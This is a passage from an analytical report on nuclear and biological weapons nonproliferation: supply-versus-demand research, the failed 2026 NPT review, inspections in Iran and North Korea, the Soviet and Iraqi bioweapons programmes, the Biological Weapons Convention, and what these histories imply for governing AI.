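Each supplier chose its own customer but had little control over whom that customer supplied, so the chain of transfers grew longer than any supplier had planned. China started its programme with Soviet help. It appears to have later given Pakistan the design documents that eventually reached Libya.

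### Whether supply or demand explains restraint

These cases suggest that help from abroad spreads nuclear weapons, but they are a biased sample because they became famous for going wrong. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann tried to test the claim across all countries. He collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries with more of these agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme, especially if they also faced military threats. He argued that civilian help makes a bomb cheaper to build and leaders more confident that their scientists could build one.

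Matthew Kroenig thought the effect of nuclear help depended on its type. In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), he counted only what he called sensitive assistance, meaning help with designing and building weapons, large amounts of weapons-grade material, or plants to produce that material. Countries that received it were more likely to get nuclear weapons than similar countries that didn't. In a 2010 exchange with Fuhrmann, he disputed that ordinary civilian help has the same effect.

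The two results could both be true, because Fuhrmann's main finding concerned which countries start weapons programmes and Kroenig's concerned which ones finish. A research reactor might encourage a government to think about a bomb, while an enrichment plant helps it to make one. But a government that secretly wants a bomb has a strong reason to ask for nuclear help, so in both studies the wish for a bomb could explain both the agreement and the weapons programme. Fuhrmann and Kroenig tried to address this by controlling for rivalries and wealth, but nobody can measure a secret intention directly.

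Even sensitive nuclear help is far from sufficient for getting the bomb. Among the countries that received it, Israel, China, Pakistan and North Korea got the bomb, but Japan, Brazil, Iraq, Iran and Libya did not.

Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) reached a more reassuring conclusion than Fuhrmann did, finding that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. The programmes give a country more technical ability, but they also attract foreign attention and make the country depend on foreign fuel and equipment that it would lose if it were caught seeking weapons.

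Other scholars put more weight on demand. Sonali Singh and Christopher Way examined 154 countries from 1945 to 2000 in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004). They found that countries with enduring rivals or frequent disputes were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, and countries with a great-power ally were less likely. Economic development also made countries more likely to seek them, but mainly up to a threshold. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber (2014) likewise found that security guarantees reduced the chance that a country would explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons.

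Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro combined the two explanations in *Nuclear Politics* (2017). They argue that a country builds the bomb only if it faces a serious threat that no ally reliably covers, and if it or a protector is strong enough to deter an enemy from attacking before the bomb is ready. This explains why many threatened countries never got the bomb and many countries that could have built one never tried.

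All of these statistical studies depend on very few successes, since only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons. Reclassifying one changes the total by a tenth, and scholars still disagree about when several programmes began. The safest conclusion is that limited supply stops some countries and a lack of demand stops others. Japan has had the means to build a bomb for decades and has chosen not to, so restrictions on suppliers do little to explain its restraint. Libya wanted a bomb but failed, largely because it could not assemble the equipment it had bought.

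Demand for nuclear weapons is harder to reduce in the countries that most worry Washington. The United States could protect South Korea, but it cannot credibly promise not to attack Iran or North Korea. It has more influence over its authoritarian partners. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that his country would follow "as soon as possible" if Iran developed a nuclear bomb. A deal that kept Iran from getting the bomb might therefore do more to keep Saudi Arabia from getting one than restrictions on what American companies sell there.

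### The treaty under strain

Members of the NPT meet every five years to review it, and they have not agreed on a substantive outcome since 2010. In 2015, the United States blocked a proposal on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022, Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). The third failure came on 22 May 2026, after four weeks of talks. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that attention in the final hours was on a clash between the United States and Iran.

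The United States insisted that the final document say that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear-weapon states for resisting serious disarmament talks. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft while criticising each other's arsenals at the same conference. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, had expired in February.

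The United Nations reports that the negotiators also dropped a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control. The United States and China had made a similar promise in 2024, but the other members lost a chance to make it a general rule.

The NPT remains legally binding without an agreed review, and no member has left because the conference failed. But the failure damages the bargain between the nuclear-weapon states and the other members. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters it was wrong for nuclear-weapon states to assume that others would keep their promises if the nuclear-weapon states did not keep theirs. Some governments that complain about the lack of progress on disarmament would probably never build a bomb, but they may be less willing to accept stricter inspections or enforce sanctions.

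The IAEA knows much less about Iran's nuclear program than it did before the attacks of June 2025. Until then, its inspectors were visiting Iranian sites almost daily. In November 2026 it still could not say where 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium were, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. By the agency's usual yardstick, that would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged most of Iran's enrichment plants, but Iran has declared another one at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

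The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. In September the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran let inspectors into its Bushehr power station that month but nowhere else. In October the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. The bombing may therefore have delayed Iran's nuclear program while leaving inspectors unable to tell by how long.

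Iran may also leave the treaty. TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* quotes a senior lawmaker saying that the bills are ready and await a decision by the state. The Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, has called withdrawal necessary for deterrence, according to Gândul's *Iranul ia în calcul dezvoltarea bombei atomice*. These statements may be bargaining threats, but Iran has been attacked twice while it had no bomb, which gives its government an obvious reason to want one.

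North Korea has already taken this route. It joined the NPT in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. It expelled the last inspectors in 2009, and the IAEA now monitors the country mainly by satellite, which lets it see new construction but not stop it. By late October 2026, North Korea had completed the outside of another extension to its enrichment plant at Yongbyon, according to Arab News' *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026). The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) reports that South Korea's unification minister has counted four working enrichment sites, and that experts think the North wants recognition as a nuclear state so that it can demand an end to sanctions.

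### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Many proposals for governing AI borrow from this history. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw such lessons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, lists the usual objections to the comparison. AI is software and hard to monitor, it develops very fast, and private companies lead it. Governments also have no shared view of its dangers like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. The main differences affect control in different ways:

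| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI | Consequence for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium, which nobody can copy | Chips are scarce, but anyone can copy a model's weights | One leak can undo years of restriction |
| Visibility | Large plants, detectable emissions and few civilian uses for the most sensitive equipment | Data centres that look the same whatever they run | Inspectors can find the building but not the purpose |
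| Ownership | Mostly states or companies under close state control | Mostly private companies with worldwide customers | Governments must restrain firms that profit from wide use |
| Pace | Years or decades from first help to a weapon | Rivals match a leading model within months | Rules go out of date before governments agree on them |

The most damaging difference between nuclear material and AI models is that models can be copied. A government that sends ten kilograms of plutonium abroad no longer has it, and the recipient can use or pass on only that amount. If a model's weights leak, the developer still has them, but everybody else may have them too. Stolen weights are also harder to detect, because a buyer needs only a single file and some chips, while Khan's customers had to order thousands of parts from workshops in several countries, which gave intelligence services many chances to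 notice. Hatz notes that even advocates of controlling chips recognise that releasing a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

The second difference matters less if inspectors concentrate on hardware. Mauricio Baker, whom Hatz cites, studied how governments verified nuclear arms agreements and argues that the difficulty of verifying AI agreements could fall to a level inspectors have handled before, if governments develop the methods early. Focusing on hardware may work for large training runs, though not for a weapons laboratory running one copied model.

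Nuclear export rules have always had to cover private firms, and some of Khan's suppliers were ordinary engineering companies looking for sales. A government can license an AI company as it licenses a maker of reactor parts, and only a handful of companies train frontier models. These companies can also see how customers use a closed model, while a maker of centrifuge parts can't see how its parts are used. But nuclear suppliers sold to a few government customers, whereas an AI company may have hundreds of millions of users and know little about most of them.

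The difference in pace is probably the hardest to overcome by better design. India's first nuclear test came 18 years after its reactor deal with Canada. After the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme, governments took six years to agree on the Additional Protocol, which strengthened inspections, and many countries took years more to accept it. If rivals trail the leading AI model by about seven months, they could match ten successive leading models in six years.

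The lack of a shared fear also limits what governments will accept. Between 1944 and 1951, Hatz writes, proposals that would normally have seemed naive were taken seriously. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946, would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. But the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and the plan failed. The NPT became possible later, when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. On this account, China would raise the same objection to an AI agreement that froze the American lead.

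Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology is useful even where the two differ, because it gives people concepts such as deterrence, warns them about what failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. But a warning is useful only if the cause of the earlier failure is also present today. That is true of the Baruch Plan, but the IAEA's difficulty in finding hidden nuclear plants does not mean that large data centres, which use so much electricity, will be equally hard to find.

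### Which lessons carry over

The lesson of Soviet nuclear aid to China applies to AI almost unchanged, because it depended on politics more than on physics. A supplier should ask what would happen if the recipient became an enemy while the technology was still useful. An AI chip stays useful for only a few years, so the risk is smaller than it was with an enrichment plant, but a model's weights could stay useful for much longer.

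The *Chips for Peace* proposal, which the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe explicitly modelled on Atoms for Peace, would share AI's benefits widely and restrict chips for countries that stayed outside. India's test shows the risk of following that model without stricter conditions of sale. A promise of peaceful use would offer even less protection with a data centre than it did with India's reactor, so suppliers should agree on inspections before delivery, define forbidden uses precisely, and keep some way of ending the recipient's access.

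Suppliers can also sell the benefits of a technology without the means of making weapons. Under a 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates gave up enriching uranium and extracting plutonium in exchange for nuclear cooperation, and it now runs four power reactors. Russia supplies the fuel for Iran's Bushehr plant and agreed to take back the used fuel. An AI company can do something similar by selling a model's answers without handing over its weights. This works less well when the users are weapons scientists, because the answers may themselves be useful to a weapons programme, whereas a bomb can't be made from a reactor's electricity.

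Of the methods used in nuclear nonproliferation, controls on materials transfer least well to AI. They slowed many nuclear programmes because every new bomb needed new material, and a country could not get that material without large plants or foreign suppliers. Chip controls also restrict a physical input, but they cannot reverse the release of model weights that are already public.

Efforts to reduce demand should carry over better, if governments aim them at weapons and not at AI. Countries are unlikely to give up a technology they use in hospitals, offices and schools. But most have been willing to give up nuclear weapons when they felt safe enough and trusted their neighbours to do the same, and a better AI model does not by itself change either condition. It might make a bomb easier to build, however, which Allison and Herzog fear could tempt governments that currently consider one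 too difficult.

The nuclear regime still restricts fissile material, which AI cannot supply. Better-funded inspectors and wider acceptance of the Additional Protocol would therefore probably do more to keep a state from building its first nuclear bomb than another restriction on AI models would. Getting inspectors back into Iran matters more than either, since Iran may already have most of the material it needs for a bomb.

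## What the ban on biological weapons achieved and why

Almost every country has joined the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), but it has no inspectors, unlike the nuclear treaty, whose inspectors account for uranium. The BWC's history therefore shows what a ban can do when nobody checks whether governments obey it. A ban on using AI in weapons laboratories would probably also have to work without inspections, since inspectors have no practical way to watch how a laboratory uses a model.

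### A ban that depends on purpose

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. The country had been developing them since the 1940s, and it destroyed its stockpile in the few years after the announcement. Nixon was giving up little, since his advisers considered the weapons slow and unpredictable and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Some of them also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction, and a superpower had more to lose than to gain if such weapons spread.

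Governments began signing the Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. Article I bans biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", and the Convention contains no list of forbidden microbes. A laboratory may therefore study a dangerous virus to develop a vaccine but not a weapon.

*The INTENT Framework* (2025), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, concludes that this definition can cope with new technology. The definition presumably covers any organism that AI helps to design, though nobody had thought of such a thing in 1972. But it also requires an accuser to prove intent. NTI considers that difficulty, and the resulting lack of verification, the treaty's critical weakness.

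A government that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. Russia, China, the United States, Britain and France can each veto any investigation there.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official custodians, with the United States and Britain. Soon after signing, it began greatly expanding its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that made medicines and vaccines while many of its institutes worked on weapons for the military. By some estimates, the whole programme employed around 60,000 people at its peak.

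*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, is the fullest account. It describes how Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent biochemist, persuaded Soviet leaders that the new techniques of molecular biology would produce better weapons. He also wanted money for a field that Soviet politics had held back for decades. Many Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and American intelligence may have encouraged this belief by using double agents to feed Moscow false information about secret weapons work. Without inspections, the Soviet Union could hide its own programme but had no good way to confirm that the American one had ended.

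In April 1979, a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk accidentally released bacteria into the air. At least 66 people died of a rare infection within weeks. The government blamed contaminated meat, and the security service removed hospital records.

Outsiders could not easily disprove the meat story. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged the Nixon administration to give up biological weapons, thought it plausible after he heard Soviet doctors present it in the 1980s. He changed his mind once he could visit the city in 1992. His team mapped where the victims had lived and worked, and found most of them in a narrow strip that stretched from the military site in the direction the wind blew on one particular day. The team published its findings in the journal Science in 1994, 15 years after the deaths.

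Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a Soviet biological weapons programme much larger than Western governments had suspected. When British and American specialists toured several of the sites in January 1991, their hosts gave civilian explanations for everything. President Boris Yeltsin, who had been Sverdlovsk's party chief in 1979, confirmed in April 1992 that the programme existed and ordered an end to it. Russia then agreed to exchange visits with the United States and Britain, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, and Russia never opened its military laboratories.

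### What inspectors found in Iraq

Iraq signed the Convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991. Its first biological weapons programme, in the 1970s, achieved very little. The government shut it down and reportedly jailed some of the managers for fraud. Iraq started again in the mid-1980s and disguised its main plant, Al Hakam, as an animal feed factory. It later said it had filled about 180 bombs and missile warheads with biological agents by the end of 1990.

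After Iraq's defeat in 1991, UN inspectors got powers that no arms control treaty provides. They could go almost anywhere, question officials, seize documents and destroy what they found. They visited Al Hakam that year but could not prove what it was for.

Inspectors made progress through foreign suppliers' records, which showed that Iraq had imported tonnes of nutrients for growing microbes, far more than its hospitals could have used. Iraq could not account for much of it. In July 1995 it admitted making biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had supervised the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. The government then admitted that it had put the agents into bombs and warheads, and led inspectors to a large collection of documents on Kamel's farm.

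Purchase records had already forced a partial admission before the defection that people often credit with exposing the programme. Even so, getting that far took four years, in a defeated country under sanctions, with inspectors who had extraordinary powers. Inspectors with only the powers of an ordinary treaty would probably have done much worse.

Governments have also wrongly accused others of developing biological weapons. In 2003 the United States told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, relying heavily on one defector who later admitted that he had lied. After the invasion, American investigators found no such laboratories.

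### Why rich programmes did poorly

The Soviet programme had all the usual advantages of a state, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that its genetic research produced much less than the leadership had hoped and little of it had become finished weapons by 1992.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that published knowledge and materials are not enough to develop biological weapons, because an organisation also has to build up practical skill and then keep it. Her book is based partly on interviews with former weapons scientists. Living things vary between batches, and a method that works in one building may fail in another or on a larger scale. The people who can solve such problems have mostly worked on them together for years.

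One of her examples is the Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, which took over production of a weapon the military had already made in Sverdlovsk. The staff had both written instructions and experienced colleagues from Sverdlovsk, but still needed several years to get the weapon into production.

Secrecy made such problems worse. Soviet security rules kept scientists in separate groups, so scientists at one institute might not know that another had already solved their problem. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also blames management. A programme learns slowly if its scientists fear punishment for failure, if officials interfere in technical decisions, or if institutes are rewarded for meeting annual targets.

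These programmes did poorly relative to their budgets and ambitions, but they did not fail completely. The Soviet Union could make older kinds of biological weapons in large quantities. Iraq was filling bombs about five years after restarting its programme, with a fairly small staff, although its weapons were crude and would probably have spread their contents badly. This evidence fits Dennis's view that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a programme without stopping it. But much of the work that took craft skill in the 1980s is now routine in commercial biotechnology, so a programme that began today might have fewer of these problems.

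The link between secrecy and failure suggests that a ban can be useful even without inspectors. Before 1969, American weapons scientists could recruit fairly openly and work with universities and companies. Under the Convention, a government that wants biological weapons has to hide the work from most of its own scientists as well as from other countries, and it gets worse results for its money.

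CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of reports by the researcher Richard Guthrie, gives the Biological Weapons Convention a major share of the credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming as widespread as many people had feared. That may be right, but the ban was also easy to keep. Many governments agreed with Nixon's advisers that the weapons were not much use, and would probably have gone without them even if there had been no treaty.

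### What AI might repair

If lack of expertise held these programmes back, AI could help them a good deal. Staff at Stepnogorsk might have used a model trained on their programme's own records to find out which of their problems their colleagues at Sverdlovsk had already encountered. Such a model would also preserve some of the knowledge an organisation loses when its specialists retire. But it could use only what people had written down, which by definition excludes tacit knowledge.

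AI might also make secrecy less of a hindrance to weapons research, because scientists who are forbidden to talk to each other could consult the same model. This seems to me the most worrying possibility in the Soviet case. But a security service that kept its institutes apart would have good reason to object to a shared model, since one spy with access to it could learn about the whole programme.

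AI is less likely to help with bad management. A ruler who punishes bad news will get false reports whether people or machines write them. A model could make a failing project look more convincing to the officials who pay for it. An official who knew little biology could use a model to check the scientists' claims, but only if the scientists supplied honest data.

The model's advice also has to be right, and in the trial by Hong and colleagues it was often wrong. According to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, a later analysis of the trial's transcripts by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, suggests that these errors, and not only missing tacit knowledge, held the novices back. Better models should make fewer such errors, but that would have been little help to a programme as badly run as Iraq's first one.

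### The failed protocol and the export lists

In 1995 members of the Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have added verification. By 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required governments to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept routine visits, and allow an investigation if another member made a serious accusation.

The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats, who could hide weapons work in undeclared buildings or pass it off as medical research. They also said visits would put companies' trade secrets and America's biodefence work at risk.

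The first objection is strong if inspections are meant to prove a country innocent, but they can also make lying harder. Inspectors disproved Iraq's story by comparing its declarations with its suppliers' records, and the protocol would have produced more declarations to compare. It would have given inspectors far weaker powers than they had in Iraq, so it might have exposed a careless government but probably not a careful one.

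Export controls filled part of the gap. Australia brought together a group of supplier countries in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. The Australia Group now consists of 42 countries and the European Union, which keep common lists of chemicals, microbes, toxins and dual-use equipment that need an export licence. Its rules are not legally binding, and neither China nor Russia belongs to it.

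Export control lists for biological materials and equipment came too late for Iraq, which had openly bought microbes and supplies from Western sellers in the 1980s. When Iraq could not get large production vessels from abroad, it took some from a civilian veterinary plant. Export controls can delay a programme and leave a trail of suspicious orders, but a country with a vaccine industry already has much of the equipment.

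Many developing countries also resent the lists. Article X of the Convention promises members the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and these countries think the Australia Group breaks that promise. Exporting countries reply that they have a sovereign right to refuse a sale that might contribute to a weapon. Restricting AI models that can help with biology would start the same argument, because a model that helps a weapons scientist could also help a hospital.

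### Accusations that nobody can settle

The State Department set out the US government's view of four authoritarian states in its annual arms control report (April 2025). Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) covers the report's finding on North Korea, and The Washington Times (2025) covers the one on China.

| State | American finding | The state's own position |
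|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme and violates the Convention | Denies it, and reports "nothing new to declare" each year |
| North Korea | Has a dedicated national offensive programme | Denies having biological weapons |
| China | Its military does toxin research with possible weapons uses, partly with AI | Says it complies with the Convention |
| Iran | Its toxin research and production capacity raise concerns | Has admitted only to "some defensive studies" |

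The accusations against Russia and North Korea are much stronger than those against China and Iran. The State Department concedes that it has difficulty telling permitted medical and defensive research in Iran from forbidden work. Iran has submitted only two of the Convention's annual declarations since 2011, and both were incomplete.

The public evidence against Russia is mostly indirect. The State Department points to costly renovations at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad that once worked on weapons, to Russia's refusal to open such sites, and to laws against disclosing what the Soviet programme did. These are good reasons for suspicion, but a country modernising its defences against disease might also renovate a laboratory and keep it closed. Secret intelligence may be more conclusive. The United States made much the same accusation in 2005, according to the Arms Control Association,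 and no procedure has confirmed or refuted it since. The United States did not discuss the matter with Russia or Iran in 2024.

Russia, in turn, has claimed since 2022 that the United States paid for biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories, which Ukraine denies. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports that the UN said in March 2022 that it had no information about any such breach, and that in November 2022 the Security Council rejected a Russian proposal for an investigation. In September 2026 a Russian deputy foreign minister was still complaining that neither the United States nor Ukraine had answered Moscow's questions. The evidence for the Russian claim is far weaker, but the treaty has no inspectors, so there is no agreed way to show that.

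### Negotiations in Geneva

Members of the Convention set up a working group in 2022 to strengthen the treaty. The group decides by consensus, so any government can block its report. By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

The rest includes some of the hardest questions, such as export restrictions, which NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes as deeply contested. Iran and Russia have raised the most objections in recent sessions, while the United States has questioned wording about legally binding verification. Even if states agreed on the whole draft, there would be no inspectors. The draft would create one body to advise on science and another to promote cooperation, and a new working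 group would continue discussing verification.

The working group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a review conference follows in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned delegates in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised diplomats, because the United States had resisted verification since 2001. Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel's *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025). Fluegel did not expect AI alone to solve the verification problem, but he urged diplomats to use the president's interest while it lasted.

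Very little followed. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a blog post by a veteran observer of the talks, reports that the White House published no plan and the American delegation submitted no working paper in December 2025. The delegation instead held a lunchtime event, and the flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as a topic. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their declarations, notice worrying research and detect outbreaks. He also said AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but he did not connect the two when he returned to verification in his last paragraph.

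The US government may also lack the staff to develop the idea. The White House had about 30 biosecurity specialists at the end of the Biden administration and now relies on a handful of people, according to UNN's *The Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons*, which relays an August 2026 Washington Post article.

### What AI could verify

AI could compare scientific papers, purchases, satellite images and official declarations from far more laboratories than human analysts could. But weapons laboratories are very rare, so even an accurate system could raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 suitable laboratories work on weapons, and an AI system flags 95% of those 10 and 2% of the innocent ones. It would flag 9 or 10 weapons laboratories and about 200 innocent ones, so fewer than 5% of its alarms would be correct.

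That would still be much better than searching at random if inspectors could visit all 210 laboratories, but under the Convention they cannot visit any. A government could also dismiss an accurate alarm as one of the many false ones. The system would have few confirmed weapons laboratories to train on, and a secret programme would publish little for it to analyse.

Other proposals are more modest. The International Science Council (2025) published a framework that specifies which events should trigger an investigation. NTI wants a process for assessing countries' compliance, modelled on international reviews of how prepared countries are for epidemics. These would be easier to agree on than a full inspection system, but they depend on governments cooperating, which a government with a weapons programme has little reason to do.

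The Biological Weapons Convention already bans the weapons however a government develops them, so a new international agreement on AI and biological weapons would not have to settle what is forbidden. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses calls for such an agreement as "disconnected from reality". He is probably right that an agreement anyone could verify soon is unrealistic.

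### Intent and ordinary laboratories

Nuclear inspectors look for particular materials and for plants with few uses outside nuclear work. In biology, the same building, equipment and staff can produce a vaccine or a weapon, and the Soviet agency Biopreparat did both. A computer running an AI model in such a laboratory would give an inspector no further sign of weapons work. To enforce a ban on using AI for biological weapons, inspectors would have to judge what both the research and the computing were for.

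Outsiders learned the purpose of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes mainly from people and records. The defectors Pasechnik and Hussein Kamel knew what the work was for, and Iraq's purchases were far larger than its stated use required. Governments that worry about AI in weapons programmes may likewise learn more from defectors, whistleblowers and unusual purchases than from inspecting data centres.

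AI also creates a new kind of record. A scientist may tell a model what the work is meant to achieve, which is better evidence of intent than a piece of laboratory equipment. Anthropic's five biology cases came from such records. But a state that runs a downloaded or stolen model keeps the records itself, so a developer that publishes a model's weights also gives up a source of evidence about what weapons scientists do with it.

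The origins of the Soviet programme also show the danger of mistrust. Soviet leaders broke a treaty they had just signed because molecular biology looked promising, nobody could check compliance with the ban, and they believed the other side was cheating. AI could now have the same effect that molecular biology had then. The United States and its allies cannot prove that they have no secret biological weapons, but they could reduce suspicion by being more open about their biodefence research, including how they use AI in it.
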